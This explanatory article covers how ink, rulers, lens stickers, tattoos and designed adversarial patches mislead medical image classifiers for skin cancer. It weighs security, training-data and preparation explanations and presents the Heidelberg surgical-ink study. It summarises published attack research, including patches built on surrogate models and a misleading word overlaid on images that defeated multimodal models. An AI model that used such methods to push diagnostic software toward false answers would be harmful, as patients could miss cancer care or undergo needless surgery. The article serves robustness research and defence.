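# Physical Changes That Can Mislead Medical Image AI, Deliberate or Accidental

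## What an imaging system sees and what can change it

Medical image AI is software that analyses a picture of the body, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina or a close-up of a mole, and returns a finding or a recommendation. Developers usually build it by training a model on thousands of images for which doctors have already confirmed the diagnosis. Hospitals, skin clinics and people at home with a phone use it to look for cancer and other diseases. In some services, patients can receive the result without a doctor looking at the image.

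A medical image usually shows things other than the body, such as a pen mark, a tattoo, a dressing, a tube, a ruler, a bubble in the gel or a smear on the lens. An artefact is anything visible in an image that is not part of the anatomy or disease under examination. Many artefacts come from a physical alteration, which is any change to the patient, the specimen or the imaging equipment, before or during capture, that affects the image. People often make such alterations, mostly for good reasons or by accident, but occasionally to change the software's output.

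### From a mole to a decision

A mole that has recently darkened may be a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (a benign mole). In England the patient first sees a general practitioner, who can refer suspicious moles along an urgent pathway that should confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days. *The technologies*, a chapter of guidance from NICE, the body that assesses new treatments for the health service, describes how AI fits into that pathway. Someone photographs the mole with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, then uploads the picture to DERM, a program from the London company Skin Analytics. Dermoscopy means examining skin through a lit magnifier, often attached to a camera, to see patterns of pigment and blood vessels that the naked eye misses.

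The lamp in the dermoscope lights the skin. The light that comes back passes through anything lying on the skin, the glass plate that touches it, and the lenses of the dermoscope and phone before it reaches the sensor. The sensor measures brightness and colour at millions of points, and it measures a hair or a speck of dust on the glass in the same way as the mole. The phone then processes the image. According to DermNet, an online dermatology reference, a camera may apply filters, reduce noise and change colour and contrast. The choice of phone and lens can therefore affect the image even when the equipment is clean. According to Skin Analytics' *What do we mean by hardware?*, the company trained and tested DERM on certain phones and lenses, and it might not perform as expected with others.

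Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) describes three steps that DERM takes after a picture is uploaded. DERM first tests whether the picture is of the expected type and shows skin. It then tests whether the picture is too dark or too blurred, and returns an error message if it is. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a mole with a ring of ink around it would pass both tests as the instructions describe them. The photographer is responsible for keeping ink out of the frame. In the third step, DERM locates the lesion (an abnormal patch of tissue) and analyses it, using "contextual information from the entire dermoscopic image". It does not use the patient's age, the mole's position or any recent change in the mole, even if the clinic's software has recorded them.

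The answer comes from a classifier, a model that assigns an image to a category, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial system that runs on a bedside dermoscope, is a simple example. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in a clinic, where the doctor takes the picture and asks for a score from 0 to 1.0. The manufacturer counts 0.50 or more as suspicious and anything lower as benign. DERM has a separate threshold for each condition it covers, and if a lesion exceeds more than one, the program returns the more severe diagnosis.

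Services use the AI's answer differently. Moleanalyzer pro gives doctors additional information for deciding on a biopsy. DERM's answer can decide more. According to NICE, if DERM labels the mole benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with the result and advice on when to come back. If it labels the mole as cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely. For the home app SkinVision, the *Instructions for Use* (2026) similarly tells users with a high-risk result to see a doctor, preferably within four weeks, and users with a low-risk result and no symptoms to check the spot again within three months. The company also has dermatologists review pictures that indicate a risk of cancer.

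So human review, where these services provide it, tends to focus on suspicious results, though some organisations have a person check every DERM output. Elsewhere, a dermatologist will probably see a nevus that an alteration has pushed over the threshold and can correct the mistake, but a melanoma pushed below the threshold may not reach the person who would have caught it.

### Two kinds of error

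A classifier of this sort can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm, or false positive, is a healthy case that the classifier flags. A missed disease, or false negative, is a diseased case that it clears. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears:

- sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
- specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)

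To tell the cases apart, doctors need a more accurate test to compare against. For a mole, that is usually a biopsy, which a pathologist examines under a microscope.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic photographs 1,000 moles and 40 of them are melanomas. At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier flags 34 of the 40 melanomas and clears 816 of the 960 benign moles, so sensitivity and specificity are both 85%. The clinic then lowers the threshold to 0.30 without changing the model. The classifier flags 38 melanomas, a sensitivity of 95%, but clears only 672 benign moles, a specificity of 70%. It catches four more melanomas, but false alarms double from 144 to 288. Skin Analytics offers customers three such settings, and the standard one is meant to achieve a sensitivity of 95% for melanoma and 90% for basal cell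 carcinoma, a more common and less dangerous cancer.

The threshold also determines whether a physical alteration changes the classifier's answer. If a smear on the lens raises a nevus's score from 0.05 to 0.20, the score quadruples but the answer is still "benign". If the same smear raises another nevus's score from 0.44 to 0.53, the patient gets a referral. A shift in score is therefore a different finding from a change of answer, and the answer is easiest to change for moles that start near the threshold. An upward shift across the threshold produces a false alarm if the mole is benign, but an upward shift on a melanoma that the classifier would have flagged anyway does no visible harm, so nobody has a reason to investigate it.

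### Nobody marks the tumour

A classifier takes a grid of numbers as input. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three numbers, for the red, green and blue light at that point, so a 224-by-224-pixel image, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers. Most of the models discussed here are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN passes small filters across the grid to detect edges and patches of colour, combines these over many layers into larger patterns, and converts the patterns into a score.

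During training, the developer labels each image, for example as "melanoma" or "nevus", and an algorithm adjusts the filters until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. This kind of label applies to the whole image and doesn't mark which pixels show disease. A dermatologist looking at the same photograph knows that surgeons draw on skin, but nothing in the calculation distinguishes a mole's pigment from pen ink. Locating the lesion first, as DERM does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the surrounding pixels still contribute to the result.

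Artefacts change pixel values in different ways. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) catalogues them in a public set of 25,331 dermoscopic images that researchers use to build skin cancer models. Hairs cross a mole as dark curved lines and break up its border. The round lens leaves dark corners, which alter the tone of the background. Ink adds strongly contrasting patterns in red, blue, purple, green or black, and a ruler adds straight edges that skin does not produce. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) uses a list of seven types, including the edge of the gel, bubbles in the gel and patches stuck to the skin.

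### Where alterations come from

Some changes are in the body itself. Tattoo pigment stays in the skin, a scar changes its texture, and a metal implant shows up on every X-ray of the region. Skin Analytics tells clinics not to use DERM on a lesion that a tattoo, a scar or hair obscures. SkinVision is stricter and advises against photographing a spot close to a visible scar.

The patient's body may have ink, a dressing, cosmetics or heart monitor electrodes on it. SkinVision's list of foreign matter to avoid includes marker, sunscreen, skin cream and powder. In its *Image Capture Guidance*, NHS Lothian, the health board for the Edinburgh area, asks clinicians to make sure the skin is clean, dry and free of cosmetics and topical medication before taking the picture.

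Preparation covers what people do to get the image, such as positioning the patient, cleaning the area or staining a slice of tissue for the microscope. In *Photography for the clinician*, a guide for British family doctors with an interest in skin, Whybrew warns that pressing the dermoscope too hard can squeeze the blood vessels and that lifting it off and putting it back without fresh fluid leaves bubbles. Finally, the equipment itself can change the image, as when dust on the glass plate or a fingerprint on a phone lens shows up in the photograph.

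The boundaries between these categories depend on purpose as much as place. Contact fluid sits on the skin, but it counts as preparation because the photographer applies it to get a clear view. An ink dot that helps the camera focus is also preparation, while an ink ring that guides a surgeon counts as something on the body, even though the two may produce much the same pixels in the image.

A nurse trained to photograph moles for human specialists could follow that training and still spoil the picture for software. Whybrew advises clinicians always to use contact fluid, to include the dermoscope's measuring scale in the shot if it has one and, if the camera will not focus, to put a small ink dot near the lesion. These steps help a dermatologist who looks at the picture later, but Skin Analytics warns against fluid, rulers and felt-tip marker in images for DERM because any of them could impair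 the program's performance.

The nurse means to draw the dot but not to change a model's output, so intent needs a careful definition. The table sorts alterations by whether the person wants to change the output and whether that person is the patient or a member of staff.

| Where | Patient, no such aim | Patient, to change the output | Staff, no such aim | Staff, to change the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
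| In the body | Decorative tattoo across a mole | Tattoo chosen to cover a mole | Scar from an earlier operation | Dot of pigment tattooed beside a mole |
| On the body | Sunscreen | Thick make-up over a mole | Surgical ink | Painted dots beside a mole |
| In the preparation | Moving as the camera fires | Twisting out of position for an X-ray | Pressing the dermoscope too hard | Crust left in place to hide a lesion |
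| On the equipment | Fingerprint on the patient's own phone | Clear sticker on the phone's camera | Dust on the glass plate | Tinted film over the clinic's lens |

Researchers have tried painted dots and, in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, transparent stickers on phone cameras. The other entries in the two deliberate columns illustrate what someone could do, and the table doesn't show how often anyone does it.

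### On the skin or in the file, hidden or in view

*Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) uses a set of photographs from Heidelberg that shows the difference between physical and digital alteration. The same moles appear with and without surgical markings. Some of the markings are physical alterations, drawn on the patient's skin before a new photograph was taken. Others are digital alterations, added to the image file on a computer after capture.

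Digital and physical alterations require different kinds of access. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, describe digital attacks that adjust pixel values by amounts too small for people to notice. The attacker must have access to the file before it reaches the model, whereas someone making a mark with a pen needs access only to the patient. But a physical alteration must still work after it is photographed. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, lists viewing distance, angle, lighting and the limits of the camera among the distortions it must withstand. This is easier in medicine than on a public road because, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, staff generally take images with standard positioning and exposure. Many digital alterations are also innocent. For example, Whybrew suggests shrinking a large photograph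 to about 20% before sending it.

It also matters whether the disease is still visible in the image. A scab over a melanoma hides it, and neither a dermatologist nor a program can recover detail the camera didn't record. A ring of ink drawn well away from a mole leaves the mole's pixels almost unchanged, so if the model's score changes, the cause is how the model uses the area around the mole. Other cases fall between these two. A few hairs hide part of the border, and a faint film on the lens shifts every colour slightly but leaves the mole easy to recognise.

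A practical way to tell these apart is to show the altered photograph to a dermatologist who has not met the patient. If she can still make the diagnosis but the model no longer can, the model is at fault. If both fail, the photograph was inadequate and someone should take it again. Without that comparison, an experiment can show that an alteration changed the output, but not whether a person would have done better.

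### Shortcuts and attacks

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the training images but is not a sign of the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical skin markings and chest drains as known examples. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that a model that relies on a shortcut can do well on standard tests but fail in more challenging conditions, such as everyday use.

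A physical attack is a physical change that someone makes in order to alter a model's output. NIST cites an early example from outside medicine, in which printed eyeglass frames mislead face recognition systems.

A patient or nurse who wanted to mislead a diagnostic system would rarely know how its model works. A "black-box" attack or test is one carried out without access to the model's design, its training data or its weights (the numbers set during training). The attacker may still be able to submit pictures and see the answers, as anyone with a skin-check app can. NIST calls this query access. Honest research can also be black-box, as when a dermatologist photographs the same moles with and without ink and runs both sets through a commercial product whose inner workings she cannot inspect.

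## Three views: a security weakness, a training fault or a preparation problem

Suppose a few dots of ink beside a harmless mole change a classifier's output from benign to malignant. A security researcher would ask who drew the dots and what that person stood to gain. A model developer would ask why the model treated ink as a sign of cancer, and a clinic manager would ask why nobody wiped the skin before taking the picture. All three could be raising valid concerns about the same photograph, but they disagree about which failure is common or harmful enough for a hospital to spend money on.

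### Who gains from a wrong answer

The security view starts from the financial incentives in American healthcare. In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues noted that the United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and they cited an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Many American doctors are paid for each procedure, while insurers spend heavily on software and staff to find claims they don't have to pay. Some doctors "upcode", or bill for a more expensive service than they provided. Finlayson and colleagues predicted that insurers would start to require an algorithm's confirmation of certain diagnoses before paying. Anyone who could influence the algorithm's answer could then influence the payment.

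This kind of cheating is also hard to catch in medicine because specialists often disagree about what an image shows. If a dermatologist altered only the pictures of borderline moles, a reviewer would find nothing obviously wrong. Hospitals are slow to replace software, so a weakness in their imaging software could last for years after someone discovered it. As late as 2013, most American hospitals coded diseases with a system published in 1978, although its successor had come out in 1990. The switch cost some large centres up to $20 million each.

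The preprint describes several people and companies with a reason to want a particular answer from a classifier. One is modelled on a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. An insurer could try to stop such a doctor by having a classifier confirm that each mole needs surgery, but the doctor could then mislead the classifier.

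| Who | Answer they want | What they gain | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist who earns a fee per procedure | Malignant | Payment for unnecessary surgery | Adding faint noise to the image file |
| Company testing a cancer drug | Smaller tumours after treatment | A successful trial | Adding faint noise to the scans |
| Health insurer | No diabetic eye disease | Fewer operations to pay for | Adding faint noise to mildly positive images |
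| Ophthalmologist | Diabetic eye disease | More operations that the insurer must cover | Fixing a patterned patch to the camera lens |

Only the ophthalmologist makes a physical alteration. The idea comes from an experiment with "adversarial patches", patterns that an algorithm designs to push a model towards a chosen answer wherever they appear in the picture. Finlayson and colleagues pasted patches into retinal photographs, chest X-rays and dermoscopic images. They designed the patches on a separate model with the same architecture as the target, so they did not need the target itself. Accuracy fell from between 87% and 95% on the clean images to below 10% on all three types.

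The same patch works on many images, so an attacker would not have to prepare a new one for each patient. A patch on the lens would also defeat a common defence, in which the imaging machine computes a short code, called a hash, from each picture as it takes it. The code no longer matches if someone changes the file later, but a patch already on the lens would be part of the original picture. The experiment doesn't show that a lens patch would work, because the researchers pasted sharp patterns into files, and a pattern stuck to a lens would be out of focus. The stickers that other researchers put on phone cameras are a closer test.

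In 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues presented the argument to doctors and policymakers in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, an article in *Science*. They added methods that are harder to call fraud. For example, rotating an image to a particular angle can change a model's answer, and a dermatologist could, in theory, hold the camera at any angle. They also added more sympathetic motives. In one scenario, a doctor is certain a patient needs a strong painkiller but expects an insurer's algorithm to refuse it, so she writes the record in whatever way will get it approved.

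Kügler and colleagues, who ran the experiment with painted dots, extended the argument to patients and staff who alter the body itself. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, suggest that someone might mislead a medical model to make money, cause harm or get treatment sooner. They were writing about altered image files and consider physical changes much harder to carry out, but a patient is more likely than a hacker to want quicker treatment. A worried patient might want a "malignant" result to get an urgent appointment, while another might want a "benign" one to keep a diagnosis off an insurance application.

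Part of this was speculation when the *Science* article came out. Its lead author, Finlayson (2019), called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* because he could not find an insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals. Insurers and regulators have since moved in that direction. *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that health insurers now use AI to help decide which treatments to approve in advance. Hospitals use AI for billing, and LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that insurers blame these tools for rising costs, while the toolmakers blame the billing system. The dispute already involves dental X-rays. In *Trust AI Just Made Your X-Ray Fight the Insurance Company*, Trust AI (2026) advertised a link between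 two dental products.

Regulators have also begun to accept image AI in drug trials. In December 2025 the American regulator, the FDA (2025), qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists to score fat, inflammation and scarring in liver biopsies. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) covers the same tool, including its use in judging whether a treatment has worked. A company with a drug in such a trial now has more motive to influence how an image model scores a biopsy. Its opportunity to do so has grown less, because pathologists still look at the whole slide and then accept or reject the tool's scores, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA cleared 1st AI tool for liver disease trials*.

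### The model learned the wrong cue

When asked whether attacks were the biggest worry about machine learning in healthcare, Finlayson answered, "Nowhere close!" He worries first about models being used on patients unlike those in their training data, and about models that learn accidental features of the data instead of the disease. Many people who build and test skin cancer models would agree.

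On the training view, ink misleads a classifier because of what it learned from the training images, so a surgeon's mark and a fraudster's mark exploit the same shortcut. Even faint digital noise may work partly for this reason. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a theory that models pick up any signal that helps them predict the training labels, including fragile patterns that mean nothing to a person. If that is right, an attacker is mostly supplying cues the model has already learned to rely on.

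Models can also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. HealthExec's *Skin cancer AI not quite ready for clinical primetime* describes tests in which the physician Maria Wei and her colleagues gave skin cancer models consecutive photographs of the same lesion and simple variations, such as a rotated picture. These changes led to wrong answers for as many as 22% of images.

Some made-up figures show how much frequency matters. A clinic takes 10,000 pictures, of which 800 contain stray ink, hair or glare, and in 5% of those the artefact changes a right answer to a wrong one, causing 40 errors. Five other patients alter their skin on purpose, and four of them mislead the AI. Accidental artefacts therefore cause ten times as many errors as deliberate changes, even though each deliberate change is 16 times as likely to cause one. A supporter of the security view could reply that the example should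 count dishonest doctors instead of patients. A patient has only a few moles, whereas a doctor can repeat a successful trick on every claim, as the Florida dermatologist's 3,000 operations suggest.

If the fault lies in training, developers can miss it because they usually test a model on images held back from the same collection they trained it on, with the same rulers and surgeons' ink. In *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, Titus Brinker and colleagues warn that held-back images can hide a model's susceptibility to such features, and they built a separate set of dermoscopic images to expose it. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Rotemberg and colleagues make a related complaint that studies in which AI outperformed dermatologists did not adequately test realistic conditions, such as a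 disease that was missing from the training images.

On this view, the remedy is better data: ink on both benign and malignant moles, more cameras, and more kinds of skin. Results so far are mixed. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a method that locates the lesion, leaves out objects such as a ruler in the corner, and replaces the surrounding skin with other realistic skin tones before training. In a test on 342 images, a baseline model classified 84.8% correctly, but only 8.5% after a very small digital change to the images. The most resistant model trained with the new method classified 27.2% of the changed images correctly, although it was less accurate than the baseline on the originals. *CAMEO* suggests, plausibly, that the baseline was fragile because it relied on the background. But a model that is right about a quarter of the time is still useless, and a test with digital changes does not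 show how well the method handles ink on skin.

An earlier paper, *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021), used changes closer to everyday photography. It tested three ways of making skin models less sensitive to differences that people would hardly notice. All three helped to some degree, though less on natural variations than on artificial ones, and none removed the problem. The training view explains these failures well, but so far it has led to only a partial fix.

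### Clinics already control the camera

On the preparation view, ink in a photograph of a mole is a problem like eating breakfast before a fasting blood test. The meal makes the result misleading, so the laboratory asks the patient to fast and come back rather than redesigning the test. The makers of DERM and SkinVision already exclude certain lesions and tell users to keep foreign matter out of the picture, and NHS Lothian asks clinicians to clean the skin. Results from pictures that break these rules reveal little about how the device performs when people use it properly.

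This view also includes human supervision, such as by the pathologists who can reject AIM-NASH's scores. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* contains a stronger demand for supervision, from researchers who tested three general-purpose models that accept both pictures and text. A single misleading word, placed over the dermoscopic image, in the file's hidden data or in both, reduced accuracy to near zero. The researchers concluded that such models need checks on their input, and that a person must review every judgement about whether a lesion is malignant.

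Their results also show that that reviewer would have to examine the picture herself. The misleading word changed the model's verdict on cancer but left the rest of its description intact, and the model's own signs of reliability did not reveal the problem. A doctor who read only the written answer would see a sensible description with a wrong conclusion. Examining the picture would take much of the time that the software was supposed to save.

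Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor who co-wrote the *Science* article, argues against waiting for models that nobody can fool. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Bracing Medical AI Systems for Attacks* (2019), he recommends that developers "release and iterate as we learn", because trying to prevent every possible attack could delay tools that might help people in rural areas with no specialist nearby. The *Science* article proposes procedural safeguards that extend the rules already governing American hospital laboratories. So people can see the cause as a security weakness and still see the remedy as preparation.

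*Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (Slee, 2019), a reply to the *Science* article, criticizes tighter procedures on the grounds that an attack and an honest "workaround" can look exactly alike. A workaround is a change someone makes to an input to correct a system's mistake. For example, welfare caseworkers in Ontario learned how to enter clients' details so that a scoring system would produce decisions closer to the caseworkers' own reading of what the client needed and the law allowed.

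The same thing could happen in a skin clinic. A dermatologist is sure that a mole is a melanoma, but the classifier labels it benign, so she tilts the camera and tries again until it flags the mole. Until the biopsy result comes back, nobody can tell whether she rescued a patient or manipulated the software to get an unnecessary operation approved. A rule allowing only one photograph, from a fixed angle, would prevent both the fraud and the rescue. Slee objects to treating doctors as the likely attackers, which he regards as the insurer's view of a dispute in which every side has interests. He also wants buyers to count the cost of supervision before they decide that a machine is cheaper than a doctor.

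### Why not send a different picture?

The sceptics' main objection to the security view is that people who want to cheat have easier ways to do it. Researchers had shown that carefully designed stickers could hide a stop sign from a self-driving car's software. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that an attacker could simply knock the sign over. That works every time and requires no skill or knowledge of machine learning, whereas the stickers take effort and expertise to design and may fail on a real car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign even if nobody attacks it.

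A fraudster could send another patient's picture instead of tampering with an image, just as someone could knock over a road sign instead of altering it. For example, a dermatologist who wants payment for an unnecessary operation could submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. The *Science* article acknowledges that fraudsters would probably begin this way. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) suggests that the alternatives to tampering are also getting cheaper.

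Finlayson and colleagues answered in the preprint that insurers could catch substituted images by comparing a new image with earlier ones of the same patient, or by searching for a picture that someone had submitted before, because retinas, X-rays and patches of skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An altered photograph of the right patient would pass both checks, so subtle tampering becomes worthwhile once insurers have blocked substitution. Finlayson later added that doctors would hesitate, for legal and moral reasons, to send a fake, but that many might feel comfortable rotating an image or choosing the most favourable of several. If he is right, the most common form of cheating will look like ordinary photography, and the engineered noise used in the experiments will be rare.

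Both answers concern people who handle image files. A patient in a clinic usually lacks the electronic access that such tampering requires, as Drenkow notes in *Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks* (2023). The patient can't swap the photograph, because the nurse takes and uploads it, but does control the skin in it. The objection about substitute pictures therefore doesn't apply to the patient, for whom a physical alteration may be the only way to influence the software.

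Altering the skin to mislead the software is useful in fewer situations than it may seem. Someone using a phone app at home also controls the camera and could photograph a friend's mole instead. A patient who wants an urgent referral can falsely tell the doctor that the mole has started to bleed. DERM ignores reported changes, so the lie would not affect its score, but it might well persuade the doctor to refer the patient anyway. Someone who wants to avoid a diagnosis can skip the appointment. Physical alteration makes most sense for a patient who has to attend, cannot change the decision by talking and knows that the software's answer will influence it.

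That patient must also not make the person taking the picture suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues separate attackers who can submit anything from those whose input must not arouse suspicion. The home user belongs to the first group if nobody reviews the pictures. In a clinic, the alteration can be visible but has to look normal. This is easier on skin than on a road sign because patients routinely arrive with ink, plasters and cream on their skin.

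No one had found a sophisticated attack of this kind in healthcare when the *Science* article appeared. Finlayson also doubted that many people would try to hurt patients this way, since researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade and few people seemed motivated to do it. The absence of known cases is some evidence that attacks are rare, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for pacemakers. A successful physical alteration leaves only a marked photograph and a wrong answer, and clinics see plenty of both without any attack.

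### What each view predicts

The views lead to different expectations about four questions that experiments and clinical records can help to answer.

| Question | Security weakness | Training fault | Preparation problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large are the effects? | Largest when someone designs the alteration to mislead a model | Largest for objects that went with a diagnosis in the training images, whoever puts them there | Small in pictures that follow the instructions |
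| Are attacks practical? | Yes, once money or access to treatment depends on the answer | Possible, but accidents do far more damage | Seldom, because staff control the camera and can repeat the picture |
| Do clinicians notice? | Not if the attacker makes the change look routine | They may see the object without knowing that it affects the model | Usually, provided that someone looks at the picture |
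| Does retraining work? | Only until attackers adapt | Yes, if the new images break the link between object and diagnosis | It helps, but cleaning the skin is simpler |

As a control in their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues replaced the designed patches with pieces of ordinary medical images that the model had classified most confidently. These control patches reduced accuracy on dermoscopic images from 87.6% to 67.5%, while designed patches made without access to the target model reduced it to 1.4%. Design clearly mattered, as expected under the security view, but the undesigned patches also lowered accuracy substantially. The control is not a fair stand-in for an accident, because a piece of a melanoma photograph contains real signs of melanoma and a smear of ink does not. A better experiment would put ordinary surgical marks and designed marks on the same patients' skin and photograph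 both.

Retraining is another way to test the training view against the security view. A developer could add thousands of images in which ink appears as often beside benign moles as beside melanomas. If the training view is right, ink should then lose most of its effect, even when a patient applies it on purpose. Under the security view, the patient will still be able to find a different mark that misleads the model. Levy and colleagues found a similar result with digital tampering, where attackers who took the defence into account evaded all five medical imaging defences tested. However, those attackers could use a model to calculate what to change, whereas a patient would have to guess which mark would work.

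## How surgical ink and scale bars changed a skin cancer system's answers

Dermatologists monitor a patient's moles by photographing them periodically and comparing the pictures. Doctors at Heidelberg University Hospital in Germany noticed that a commercial CNN changed its classification of some moles from benign to malignant, even though the moles had not changed since an earlier visit. The pictures it classified as malignant showed surgical ink.

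The ink was gentian violet, a purple-blue dye that surgeons use to mark skin before an operation. It was an obvious possible cause of the changed answers, but the lighting, the angle or the amount of gel could also have differed between visits. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) therefore compared pictures of the same moles with and without ink in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. Their results apply to the program as it was in 2018, and its maker has since released newer versions.

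### The same moles, before and after marking

Between August and November 2018, the researchers photographed 107 nevi on clean skin, drew on the skin with a gentian violet marker and photographed the same nevi again. They gave both sets of pictures to the CNN, an earlier version of Moleanalyzer pro, the bedside program that Miller and colleagues later tested in Australia. The CNN was approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. Each nevus was compared with itself, so the patient's age or the shape of the nevus could not explain a difference in score.

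The study also included 23 melanomas, and the researchers digitally copied ink onto the photographs of these. Copied ink might not affect the CNN as real ink does, because it can have sharper edges and does not sink into the creases of the skin, so the researchers compared the CNN's scores for real and digital ink on the same 20 nevi. The scores were similar, which makes it reasonable to consider the nevus and melanoma results together. However, 20 benign moles are a small sample, and the check could have missed a modest difference or one that appears only on melanomas.

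Finally, the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures by hand. That gave three versions of each of the 130 lesions, or 390 pictures.

| Picture | Nevi cleared, of 107 | Specificity | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean skin | 90 | 84.1% | 22 | 95.7% |
| With ink | 49 | 45.8% | 23 | 100% |
| Ink cropped out | 104 | 97.2% | 23 | 100% |

Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the 95% confidence intervals for specificity, which allow for random variation in the sample, do not overlap. The interval was 76.0% to 89.8% on clean skin and 36.7% to 55.2% with ink. The rise in sensitivity comes from a single melanoma and is no reason to think that ink helps the program find cancer.

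The average score for a nevus rose from 0.16 to 0.54 with ink. These averages almost exactly match the share of nevi that the program flagged, which was 17 of 107 (0.16) on clean skin and 58 of 107 (0.54) on inked skin. Scores mostly close to 0 or 1 would produce such a match. If the scores were distributed that way, the ink raised many of them across most of the scale, rather than only pushing a few borderline cases over the threshold.

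Ink affected the order of the system's scores less than it affected the yes-or-no answers. Researchers measure the order with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen nevus. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. With ink beside every lesion, the AUC fell from 0.969 to 0.922. Among the 2,461 possible pairings of the 23 melanomas with the 107 nevi, the number in the wrong order rose from about 76 to about 192.

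A clinic could recover some of the lost specificity by raising the threshold, but only if every picture contained ink. Most clinics mark some moles and not others, so a threshold high enough to classify inked nevi as benign could miss melanomas on unmarked skin.

### A thousand lesions

Melanomas made up 18% of the lesions in the experiment, a far higher share than in many clinics. A more typical clinic might photograph 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas and 980 are nevi. If the program were as accurate there as it was in Heidelberg, it would wrongly flag about 156 of the nevi as melanomas on clean skin, and about 531 if every picture contained ink.

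The system would find about 19 melanomas without ink and 20 with it, but a much smaller share of the lesions it flagged as malignant would be melanomas when there was ink, about one in 28 compared with one in nine on clean skin.

No clinic marks every mole with ink. If staff had marked a random tenth of the nevi in this example, there would be about 193 false alarms, 38 more than with no ink. But the choice is not random, because staff often mark a mole that a doctor has already decided to remove. A false alarm then doesn't change the decision, but it seems to confirm it and gives the surgeon less reason to reconsider. Ink does more harm when the doctor is still undecided about the mole in the picture and the mark was made for another reason, such as to indicate a neighbouring lesion or to help a nurse find the right spot.

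### What the score depended on

The researchers used heat maps to see which parts of the pictures affected the system's score. The method calculates, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly lighter or darker, then colours the picture accordingly. The maps linked the blue marks to the extra false alarms.

A heat map is weak evidence by itself because the method used to draw it can affect which areas it highlights. *CAMEO* used a different mapping method and a different skin model, and its maps kept highlighting a ruler in the upper right corner of the pictures. The paper attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. The fix was to blank out that corner of every map, an area covering the top 30% and the right-hand 40%.

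Cropping is a more direct test because it removes the ink. False alarms fell from 58 to three. That is also far fewer than the 17 on clean skin, so the ink cannot have been the only thing outside the mole that raised scores. Hair, glare or the tone of the surrounding skin may have contributed. Cropping also makes the mole fill more of the frame, which could have helped for reasons unrelated to ink. The clearest evidence is still the comparison of the first two sets of pictures, where the researchers added ink and changed nothing else.

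Winkler and colleagues suspected that ink had been more common in the melanoma pictures used for training. Ink may also raise the score because it looks like disease. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) labels artefacts in 20,211 public dermoscopic images and lists the structures that people most often confuse with each one. The list for ink includes the blue-white veil, a hazy bluish area within a lesion that dermatologists treat as a warning sign of melanoma. Photographs taken before and after marking can't separate these two explanations, because the score would rise after marking in either case.

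Neither explanation means that every inked nevus must be classified as "malignant", and 49 were not. Marks differ in size, shade and distance from the mole, and the mole itself also matters. Many classifiers add up the evidence and then compress the total into a range from 0 to 1, so two moles with scores near zero can be very different distances from the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mark multiplies the odds of "malignant" by 200. A nevus that starts at 0.001 rises to 0.17 and is still classified as benign, while one that starts at 0.05 rises to 0.91. Without the ink, both scores would have looked reassuring, and a doctor could not have guessed which mole's classification the ink would change.

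### How far the ink result reaches

The nevi were not biopsied, so a few could have been early melanomas that the doctors had wrongly labelled benign. That would make the specificity figures slightly inaccurate, but it would not explain the effect of the ink, because the same moles were photographed with and without it.

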